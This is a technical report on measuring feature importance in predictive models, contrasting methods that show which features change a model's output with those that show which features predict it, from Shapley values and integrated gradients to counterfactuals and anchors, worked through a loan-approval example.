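# Which input features predict a model's output, and which ones change it

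## The model, its inputs and two questions about them

Feature importance, a topic in machine learning and statistics, concerns how much each part of an input matters to a predictive model. A part may be an applicant's income, one pixel of a photograph or a fact stated in a prompt. The interest is often practical, as when a rejected applicant wants to know what to change or an auditor wants to know whether race played a role.

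Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure a feature's importance. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 of them into one framework. The methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

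A feature can matter to a model because altering it changes the output, or because knowing it helps someone predict the output. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where scores based on these two senses have opposite signs. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict diabetes. For a 30-year-old patient with a glucose level of 99, it returned a probability of 0.235. Under SHAP, a widely used method that measures the effect of altering features, the patient's age pushed that probability up. Under their own method, which scores features by how well they predict the output, age pushed it down. Some of the gap may come from how each method estimates its scores, but the two methods also measure different things.

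### Models, features and input distributions

A model is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, x2, ..., xd) and returns an output f(x), usually a number such as a probability of default. Each component of x is a feature. The internal workings of f don't matter here, so a neural network and a lookup table that return the same output for every input are the same function.

The input distribution describes how often each combination of feature values occurs among the inputs the model receives. A capital X stands for an input drawn at random from that distribution, and a small x stands for one particular input. Features in real inputs are rarely independent. For example, people with high incomes tend to have high savings, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

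The function and the distribution are separate objects. The function has an output for every possible combination of input values, including combinations that never occur. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example with two features, x1 and x2, that are always equal. One model returns x2, and another returns the average of x1 and x2. Both models give the same output on every real input, so they can't be told apart using real data, however much there is. On the artificial input (2, 0), the first model returns 0 and the second returns 1. Changing x1 changes the second model's output but never the first's.

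### Altering a feature, or knowing it

With both objects in place, the two questions are easy to state:

- What happens to the output if someone alters this feature and leaves the other features as they are?
- How much better can someone guess the output if they know this feature?

A feature's sensitivity is how much altering it changes the model's output, and its predictive relevance is how much knowing it helps predict that output. Rawal and colleagues connect these measures with two older research methods. In sensitivity analysis, which is common in chemistry and engineering, researchers perturb an input and record the response. In ablation studies, which began in medicine, they remove a part and record what is lost.

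The two questions also require different access to the model. A record of past inputs and outputs can be enough to measure predictive relevance, but an investigator who wants to measure sensitivity directly must be able to run the model on inputs they create, often many times. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra runs to explain one prediction, according to Rawal and colleagues.

A small example shows the two answers coming apart. Take a model with two binary features. Each feature equals 1 in half of all inputs, and the two features agree in 90% of inputs. The model returns f = x1. For something to picture, let x1 mean "income above the threshold", let x2 mean "savings above the threshold", and let an output of 1 mean that the bank approves the loan. A thousand typical applications then look like this:

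| Income (x1) | Savings (x2) | Applications | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 |

Flipping x2 doesn't change the output in any row. But someone who sees only x2 and guesses that the output equals x2 is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Without seeing x2, they could be right in at most 500.

The example is adapted from one in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). In the original, the two features always agree. Here they agree 90% of the time, so the bank's files contain some mixed applications, though these are rare, and anyone can check what the model does with them.

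### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose an analyst wants to know what output goes with high savings. The thousand applications offer two ways to find out.

The analyst can average the model's outputs over only the applications with high savings. The model approves 450 of these 500 applications, so the average is 0.9. Or the analyst can change the savings field to "high" in all 1,000 applications, run the model again and average the outputs. The model then approves 500 of the 1,000, so the average is 0.5.

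Observing a value means selecting the applications that already have it, while setting a value, also called an intervention, means writing it into an application. Observing keeps the usual link between savings and income, so applications with high savings also tend to have high incomes. Setting breaks that link, because changing the savings field leaves the income field as it was.

To write each procedure as a formula, let S be the set of features with known or fixed values, x_S those values, and X_rest the remaining features.

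Conditional expectation: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the average output over inputs in which the features in S really take the values x_S.

Marginal expectation: E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is the average output when the features in S are held at x_S and the rest come from the input distribution without regard to x_S. The rest do keep their links with one another. If income and loan amount go together, they still go together after someone has overwritten savings. (Some methods cut those links as well. Covert and colleagues list one, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws every missing feature separately.)

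Statisticians who study causes use Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(X1 = x1), to show that someone has set X1 to x1. It distinguishes the average of a quantity under that intervention from its average among cases where X1 happens to equal x1. The two averages differ when a hidden common cause, such as family wealth, drives several features. Observing a high income is then evidence of family wealth, and so of high savings, but setting the income gives no evidence of either.

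Computing the effect of do(X1 = x1) usually requires knowing which variables cause which. Janzing and colleagues point out that a model's output is an exception. They distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program. The true features may cause one another, but the entered values do not, and f depends only on the entered values. The effect of setting some of them is therefore the marginal expectation, which anyone who can run f and sample inputs can compute.

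That result covers only changes to the form, not changes to the applicant's life. The online text *Shapley Explanations* illustrates the difference with a loan applicant who might ask what would happen if they resubmitted the application with a different income on it, or what would happen if they raised their income. If the applicant always saves a fixed share of their pay, a raise would also increase their savings, so both fields would change in the model's input. Predicting the output after a raise therefore requires a causal account of the applicant's finances, which neither of the formulas above supplies. The literature confusingly uses "interventional" for both kinds of change. Here, an intervention is an edit to the form.

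Observing a feature's value and setting it give the same result if the features are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and marginal expectations then agree, and that without independence they generally do not. Raskutti and colleagues prove a related result about causes. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, observing a value is as good as setting it, but hardly any input to a deployed model is assigned at random.

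*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares two feature rankings on ordinary datasets, one from marginal sampling and one from an approximation to conditional sampling that draws replacement values from similar cases. It measures their agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On an insurance dataset tau was 0.80 to 0.82, so the choice of sampling method made little difference. On California house prices it was 0.47 to 0.58. As expected, the largest changes came from strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude.

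### The model's output and the real outcome

The number the model returns, f(x), is only an estimate of the outcome, Y. For a bank, Y is whether the applicant repays. The model may be wrong about Y, and a feature can matter to either the output or the outcome without mattering to the other. If a bank's model ignores a person's debts, then editing the debts on the form doesn't change the score, even if many borrowers default because of their debts.

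Crossing the two questions with the two targets gives four:

| | Output: the model's score | Outcome: whether the applicant repays |
|---|---|---|
| **Change** | If someone edits the income on the form, does the score move? | If the applicant's income really rises, does repayment become more likely? |
| **Predict** | Does knowing the income help someone guess the score? | Does knowing the income help someone guess whether the applicant will repay? |

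Raskutti and colleagues give formal definitions that fit the cells. A feature has "functional" relevance if changing it changes the output, and "causal" relevance if changing it changes the outcome. They define two kinds of relevance for predicting the outcome, Y. A feature has "statistical" relevance if it carries any information about Y, and "risk-based" relevance if leaving it out makes the best available predictor worse. These last two definitions describe predicting the output if Y is replaced with f(X).

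People easily confuse the columns. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines this confusion in business research, where authors compute how a model's predictions vary with a feature and then write as if they had found how the real outcome varies with it, usually without stating that step. Notation adds to the confusion because Janzing and colleagues use Y for the model's output, while most other authors use it for the outcome. Wanting to know about the outcome is legitimate. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) calls this aim "natural" importance, as opposed to "model" importance, and raises the question of whether scores designed for models work well for natural phenomena.

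Methods are harder to classify than questions. Permutation importance, one of the oldest methods, shuffles a feature's values among the rows of a dataset and records how much the model's accuracy drops. Rawal and colleagues class it with the methods based on prediction. In the framework of Covert and colleagues, however, shuffling is marginal removal, which is a way of setting values, and accuracy is measured against the true outcome. The method therefore belongs in the table's row for setting values and its column for the true outcome. Other methods compare guesses with the model's own output, so Covert and colleagues distinguish the two comparisons.

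The rest of this report is mainly about the output column. The loan example falls entirely in that column because it has a model and its inputs but no record of who repaid.

### The Shapley formula

Many methods, both for finding which features change a model's output and for finding which ones predict it, use the same calculation. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in cooperative game theory, to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who contributed to it. When applied to a model, the calculation treats the features as the players.

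The arithmetic needs a value function v, a rule that assigns a number to each subset of features. Start with no features and add them one at a time, in some order. Each feature, as it arrives, raises or lowers v by some amount. That amount can depend on which features came before it, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

φ_i = (1/d!) × Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of feature i, d is the number of features, R runs through all d! orders, and S_R is the set of features that precede i in the order R. With two features there are only two orders, and the value of feature 2 is

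φ_2 = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({1}) ]

where ∅ is the empty set. The Shapley values of all the features add up to v with every feature present minus v with none. A feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero. That guarantee is about v, however, and whether it carries over to features that f does not use depends on the choice of v, which is where a long dispute begins.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, as Covert and colleagues observe, so somebody has to choose a v that defines "the output with only these features". The two leading candidates are the conditional and marginal expectations, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Using the conditional expectation as v produces conditional Shapley values, which they call observational. Using the marginal expectation produces interventional Shapley values. In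 both cases v is f(x) with every feature present and the average output E[f(X)] with none, so both kinds of Shapley value divide up the difference between this output and the average one.

The formula can serve other purposes with a different v. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defines v over the whole input distribution instead of a single input, as minus the mean squared error when f(X) is predicted by its conditional expectation given the features in S. This error equals the variance of the output when no features are known and falls to zero when all of them are. The Shapley values then divide that variance among the features according to how much each improves the prediction.

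For the loan model and an applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the conditional and marginal versions of v differ only for savings alone, where the conditional expectation is 0.9 and the marginal expectation is 0.5. Both give 0.5 for the empty set, 1 for income alone and 1 for income and savings together.

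## Importance as the effect of changing a feature

Measuring a feature's sensitivity takes two runs of the model. Run it on an input x, then replace the value of feature i with another value x_i′, leave every other feature as it is, and run it again. The sensitivity is the difference:

f(x_i′, x_rest) − f(x_i, x_rest)

The effect of changing a feature depends on the new value and on the other features. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both high income and high savings. Changing an applicant's income from low to high then changes the decision only if the applicant has high savings.

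Some philosophers apply this idea to causes in general. According to manipulability theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Defining "the right way" is hard. A barometer reading correlates with storms because both depend on air pressure, and moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. But someone who checked the air pressure first and moved the needle to match would still find that the needle's position correlated with storms.

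The philosopher James Woodward excludes such cases by setting four conditions on an intervention. The intervention alone must determine X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving a patient a drug does when the placebo effect causes the recovery. It must not be caused by something that affects Y by another route. And it must not change Y's other causes, except any between X and Y.

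These conditions are often hard to meet in experiments on people, but an edit to one field of a model's input meets them easily because the entered values don't affect one another. Woodward also measures an effect as a difference between two settings of X with the background held fixed. For a model, that background is x_rest.

A single edit to a single input rarely gives people the summary they want, so researchers have developed methods that make different changes and average over different things:

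| Method | Change | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A tiny step in one feature | Nothing |
| Baseline replacement | One feature takes its value from a reference input | Nothing |
| Integrated gradients | All features move together from the reference input to the actual one | Points along the way |
| Permutation importance | One feature takes its value from a random row of the data | All rows |
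| Interventional Shapley value | Groups of features take their values from a random row | Rows, and the orders in which features arrive |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change that alters the decision | Nothing |

### Small steps and baselines

The gradient, ∂f/∂x_i, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly. In a linear model it is the feature's coefficient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can mislead, using the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

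Baseline replacement changes a feature by a larger amount. The analyst chooses a reference input, such as an all-black image, and replaces one feature's value with its value in that reference. With a baseline of 0, the feature in the example above scores f(2) − f(0) = 1. But replacing one feature at a time can miss features when either one is enough to produce the output. If a bank approves anyone with high income or high savings, an applicant with both is still approved when either is replaced with a low baseline value, so both features score zero.

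Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all the features together along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The Shapley formula also divides this difference among the features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version with value function v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), in which features outside S take their baseline values. This method can disagree with integrated gradients. For f = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x1 the whole change of 1 because x1 is the smaller feature all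 along the straight line from baseline to input. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½ because neither raises the output until the other has also changed from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects to the equal split because it hides whether a feature makes an interaction possible early in the move from baseline to input or benefits from it later, and proposes a division that depends on the path.

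### Averages over the data

An analyst can draw replacement values from the data instead of choosing one baseline. Permutation importance does this by shuffling one column. In the loan example, shuffling the income column changes the output for about 500 of the 1,000 applications, and shuffling the savings column changes it for none.

A permutation score describes only one model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that a feature can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another. They compute the range of a feature's importance across all the models in a class that predict well. They applied this method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on race and sex. The range can be informative even about a proprietary model that outsiders can't run.

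Rankings are least stable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features with equal weight in the process that generated the data. For any model in which one feature ranks higher, an equally accurate model exists in which the other does. In the paper's simulations, SHAP rankings of such pairs flipped close to half the time. Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, but it is a poor guide to which feature another model will use.

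Interventional Shapley values use the marginal expectation as the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Random Baseline Shapley, a name that describes one way to compute it: pick a row of the data as the baseline, compute the Baseline Shapley values, and average the results over many rows. Consider the loan applicant with high income and high savings, at the input (1, 1). Half the rows have low income, and against those baselines the applicant's income scores 1. Against the other half it scores 0, so its average is 0.5. Savings scores 0 against every row. The values of v at the end of the previous section give the same result:

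φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ_2 = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

The zero for savings illustrates the dummy axiom, which requires every dummy feature to get a score of zero. A feature is a dummy if f(x_i, x_rest) = f(x_i′, x_rest) for all values of x_i, x_i′ and x_rest. Interventional Shapley values satisfy the axiom because replacing a dummy's value never changes the output of f, and so never changes v. Janzing and colleagues count this in favour of interventional values, though others dispute that an explanation should satisfy the axiom.

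For a linear model, f(x) = β_1x_1 + ... + β_dx_d + b, the interventional Shapley value has a simple form, which Chen and colleagues give:

φ_i = β_i(x_i − μ_i)

Here μ_i is the average value of feature i. When the feature is added to a group, its term in the expected output changes from β_iμ_i to β_ix_i and the other terms stay the same, so the order in which features are added doesn't matter. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and the average income is $40,000. For an applicant who earns $55,000, income contributes 2 × (55 − 40) = 30 points. The formula also fits the loan example, where β_1 = 1, β_2 = 0 and both averages are 0.5.

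Other methods give almost the same answer when a model is close to linear. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) studied scores that are complete, satisfy the dummy axiom, add up when models are added, and change little when the model changes little. For a smooth model, any such score equals the gradient times (x_i − x_i′), plus a remainder whose upper bound shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. So if two such methods share a baseline but disagree substantially, the model must be curved. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and they keep only additivity in their own framework.

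### Unrealistic inputs and the choice of baseline

Most of these methods run the model on inputs that no one has submitted. For example, mixing two people's records can produce a record of a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that combinations very different from the training data could distort Shapley-style scores. They saw the same problem in a common test of explanations, in which researchers alter the pixels with the highest scores and check how far the output falls. The output may fall simply because the network was not trained on images like the altered one.

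Philosophers have a related dispute about whether "X causes Y" can be true if no intervention on X is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts that let X be set to any value from accounts that require the intervention to be possible in some sense. An analyst can enter any combination of feature values into a model, so the model's sensitivity to a feature is well defined even at impossible combinations. But training did nothing to make the model's outputs sensible for such combinations, so those outputs may be accidental.

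The baseline also affects the scores. Integrated gradients multiplies by (x_i − x_i′), so with an all-black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even if the network is responding to a black shape. Interventional Shapley values average over baselines, but they too measure distance from a reference point. In the credit-score example, an applicant who earns exactly $40,000 gets zero for income, although another thousand dollars would still add 2 points. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets zero, but a feature the model uses can also get zero.

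### What a score reveals about nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large group of feature attribution methods, a feature's score can give no information about what would happen to the model's output if the feature changed a little.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also requires that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near the input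 with a variety of piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

A model with one feature, income, shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is $0. Two models both return 0.6 at $50,000 and 0.1 at $0, so any complete method gives income a score of 0.5 in both. But the first model's output is still rising at $50,000, while the second's peaked at a lower income and is falling. More income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second. A complete method can also give income different scores in two models that are identical between $40,000 and $60,000, because their outputs differ at $0.

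Suppose someone uses only the score to say whether the output is rising or falling. Let p be their chance of being right on the rising model they handle worst, and q their chance on the falling model they handle worst. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1. Using the score is "no better than guessing" in the sense that guessing without it already reaches 1, whether by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or by always answering "rising" (1 + 0).

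SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem's p and q are worst cases, so SHAP might still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside the worst cases. First, they analysed a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under a condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

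They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as random guessing.

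Gradients have an advantage here because they use no distant baseline. The same paper proves that they always detect whether a feature matters if the change is small enough. Over longer distances they can fail, as they do on the flat part of the ReLU example. The safest method is therefore one that changes the input in the way the question specifies. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on those changes. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

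### Importance from counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation also comes from querying the model directly. It describes a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, give the example of Peter, whose bank has denied him a loan and who would have received it if he had earned 10,000 more a year. The standard search looks for the input x′ that minimises

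L(f(x′), y_target) + λ d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model gives the desired decision, the second is small when x′ is close to the original input, and λ sets the balance between them.

A counterfactual shows one way to change the decision, but there may be many others. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use sets of counterfactuals to test whether a feature's value is necessary or sufficient for the decision. In one of their examples, a model returns 1 if 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 is at least 0.5. At the input (1, 1, 1), changing x1 to 0 changes the decision, while changing x2 or x3 alone does not. So x1 = 1 is necessary at that input, but it isn't sufficient, because the total drops to 0.4 if x2 and x3 are both 0.

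Researchers found that the features SHAP and LIME ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output. On two datasets, about income and credit, a search that could change any feature except the top three found more counterfactuals than a search that could change only one of those three.

Later work turns such sets into importance scores. In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) score each feature by the share of counterfactuals in which it changes. They trained a model on 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa, selected 200 severe ones and generated ten counterfactuals for each. Driving experience changed most often, in 34% of counterfactuals, and junction type came third. SHAP ranked junction type first and driving experience third. The FLEX scores also varied between groups of similar accidents. Driving experience scored highest in a group with inexperienced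 drivers, and junction type in a group with experienced ones, although each group contained only five accidents.

CID also uses altered inputs that fail to change the decision. Conti and colleagues generate 50 of these and 50 that do change it, then measure how much each feature's values overlap between the two sets. A feature with similar values in both sets gets a low score, however often it changes. On two medical datasets, CID did better than established methods on tests of faithfulness to the model, but its scores varied more from run to run than those of an earlier counterfactual method.

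All these scores depend on which changes the search allows. Keshtmand and colleagues did not allow changes to features such as age and sex, so these features score zero even if the model relies on them heavily. *Local MDI+* (2025) points out that a search without restrictions can return impossible values. Its method avoids this by choosing a real case from the training data that received a different prediction.

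Realistic counterfactuals can, however, give credit to a dummy, a feature that has no effect on the output. Suppose a loan applicant has low income and low savings. Raising income alone is the smallest change that wins approval, but only 50 of the 1,000 applications combine high income with low savings, while 450 have both high. A search that favours common combinations may therefore raise both features. Savings then gets credit because it is usually high when income is high, even though raising it did not affect the output.

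## Importance as what a feature tells about the output

The link between income and savings makes it harder to find out what would change the bank's decision, but easier to guess the decision. Suppose a clerk has to guess the model's output for an application and can see only some of the fields. A set of features has predictive relevance to the extent that seeing it improves the clerk's guesses.

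Turning this into a number requires a penalty for wrong guesses, such as squared error. Let g be any rule that takes the known values x_S and returns a guess. The smallest average penalty that any rule can achieve is

error(S) = min over g of E[(f(X) − g(X_S))²]

and the predictive relevance of S is error(∅) − error(S). With no features to look at, the best guess is the average output, so error(∅) is the variance of the output. Relevance is never negative because g is free to ignore what it receives. Other penalties give other measures, and one of them, log loss, gives relevance in bits.

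### The best prediction is the conditional expectation

Under squared error, the best rule has a simple form. Take only the inputs in which the known features have the values x_S, and let m be the average output over those inputs, which is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Suppose the clerk guesses some number c. Writing f(X) − c as (f(X) − m) + (m − c) and squaring gives

E[(f(X) − c)² | x_S] = E[(f(X) − m)² | x_S] + 2(m − c) E[f(X) − m | x_S] + (m − c)²

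The middle term is zero because m is the average of f(X) over these inputs. The first term doesn't depend on c, and the last term is smallest when c = m, so m is the best guess. The same argument works for every value of x_S, and it doesn't depend on how the model works or which features cause which.

In the loan example, the clerk's best guess without any information is 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. A clerk who sees the savings field should guess 0.9 if savings are high and 0.1 if they are low. That guess is off by 0.1 in 90% of cases and by 0.9 in the other 10%, so the average squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Savings therefore has a relevance of 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which is 64% of the variance. Income has a relevance of 0.25, the whole variance, because a clerk who sees it never guesses wrong.

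### Conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values use the conditional expectation as the value function, so v(S) is the best prediction of the output from the features in S. When a feature is added to S, its contribution is the amount by which knowing its value changes that prediction.

Take the applicant with high income and high savings. If the clerk sees income first, the prediction goes from 0.5 to 1 and then stays there. If the clerk sees savings first, it goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

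φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.3

φ_2 = ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.2

Savings gets 0.2 although the model never reads it. The interventional values for the same applicant were 0.5 and 0.

For a single applicant, a feature can also move the prediction the wrong way. An applicant with high income and low savings is approved, but a clerk who sees only the low savings will lower the guess from 0.5 to 0.1. This applicant's conditional Shapley values are 0.7 for income and −0.2 for savings. Such cases are rare enough that seeing savings improves predictions on average. Applying the Shapley formula to the reduction in average squared error, instead of to one applicant's prediction, gives 0.17 to income and 0.08 to savings, which add up to the total reduction of 0.25.

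Correlation also moves credit between features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the linear model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, where each feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). When the features are independent, both kinds of Shapley value equal the coefficients 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 instead have correlation ρ, the expected value of x3 given x2 = 1 is ρ, so the best prediction of the output from x2 alone is 2 + 3ρ. Averaging over the feature orders gives x2 a conditional score of 2 + ρ/2 and x3 a score of 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8 the scores are 2.4 and 2.6, and as the correlation approaches 1 both approach 2.5. The interventional scores remain 2 and 3 at every correlation.

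### An argument from the laws of probability

Covert and colleagues also arrive at the conditional expectation, but without choosing a penalty. Since most models can't run with inputs missing, an analyst needs a second function, F(x_S), which ignores the missing features and agrees with f when every feature is present. Many functions meet these requirements, such as one that replaces missing features with zeros or one that replaces them with averages.

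To narrow the choice, Covert and colleagues treat the outputs as probabilities. A classifier's output f(x) estimates the probability of an outcome given the whole input, so they treat F(x_S) as an estimate of its probability given only part of the input. The estimates for different subsets then have to fit together. They call F consistent with an input distribution q if its estimates satisfy two laws: the probabilities of events that exclude one another add up, and P(A | B) equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). Their Proposition 6 shows that exactly one F is consistent with a given q:

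F(x_S) = E_q[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

Proposition 7 gives the same result for regression models, whose outputs estimate an average instead of a probability.

The loan example shows why only one answer is possible. Suppose the model estimates the probability of repayment as 1 for applicants with high income and 0 for everyone else. Among applicants with high savings, 90% have high income. The estimate for someone known only to have high savings must be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. An estimate of 0.5 would fit a population in which income and savings are independent.

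Covert and colleagues sort other ways of removing features by the population each one fits. Replacing missing features with fixed values fits a population in which everyone has those values, and drawing each missing feature separately fits one in which all features are independent. Some methods fit no population, including TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees) and methods that blur part of an image.

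These propositions show that anyone who has chosen an input distribution and wants a probability given partial information must use the conditional expectation. They don't show that an explanation has to be such a probability. An analyst who writes "high" into every savings field and reports an average output of 0.5 breaks no law of probability, because that number describes the effect of an edit and isn't an estimate for people who have high savings. Consistent predictions can also be inaccurate, since q may describe the real inputs poorly. Covert and colleagues accept that other ways of removing features may be better for users who want to know how the model calculates its output.

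Covert and colleagues also draw on psychology to support the conditional expectation. When people imagine how a bad event could have been avoided, they tend to replace something surprising with something more normal, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the downhill rule. Averaging over the conditional distribution similarly gives more weight to plausible alternatives. The argument is weak because how people assign blame for accidents doesn't show what a model does, and because Covert and colleagues describe their review of the psychology as far from comprehensive.

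### Anchors

A Shapley value describes one prediction and is hard to apply to the next applicant. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explanations that people can apply to new inputs. In their view, people understand a model only if they can predict its output on inputs they haven't seen. Their example is a model that classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. An explanation that gives the word "not" a positive weight is accurate for that sentence, but a reader who applied it to a sentence containing "not good" would guess wrong.

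An anchor is a rule, such as "the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad'", under which the output almost always stays the same. Let A be a set of conditions that the input x satisfies, and let Z be an input drawn from some chosen distribution. Then A is an anchor if

P(f(Z) = f(x) | Z satisfies A) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the rule's precision. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95 and, among rules that meet it, prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the probability that Z satisfies the rule. Their basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it runs the model on sampled inputs until it has enough samples to identify the condition that gives the highest precision. The search stops when the rule's precision passes the threshold.

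For a model that predicts whether a loan will go bad, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. Another anchor exposed a fault in a system that answers questions about photographs. For one picture of a dog, the word "What" was enough to make the system answer "dog", even when the question was about the floor. In a user study, people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour more accurately and with less effort than people given linear explanations or no explanations.

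Short rules can describe how a complicated model behaves on a large share of its inputs. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier version of the work, tested the method on models made of 400 decision trees. Two anchors covered 65% of the inputs to a model that predicts income, and two covered 81% for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Both cases were favourable because the models behaved simply over most of their inputs.

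An anchor's precision depends on where the sampled inputs come from. *Anchors* keeps the rule's features fixed and draws the rest of the row from the data as a whole, which breaks the link between the two parts. In the loan example, this gives the rule "savings are high" a precision of 0.5, the same as the marginal expectation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines precision over the real inputs that satisfy the rule, which gives 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, "savings are high" would be an anchor under the second definition but not the first. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) also objects to the extra distribution that the sampling introduces. The relevant figure for someone applying the rule to real loan applications is 0.9, because that is how often they will be right.

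Other researchers look for rules that guarantee the output. An abductive explanation, which *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) defines formally, is a set of features S such that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′_S = x_S

and such that the guarantee fails if any feature leaves the set. No input distribution appears in this definition. It covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur, so it concerns what edits to the other features can do to the output. High income is an abductive explanation of the loan approval. High savings is not, and it would not become one even if every real applicant with high savings also had high income, although its precision on real applications would then be 1.

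Anchors seldom provide such a guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared rules that a program had proved sufficient with those from Anchors and a similar sampling method, and at most 25% of the sampled explanations were sufficient. Proving that a rule is sufficient takes longer, and, according to *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), the resulting rule can contain more conditions.

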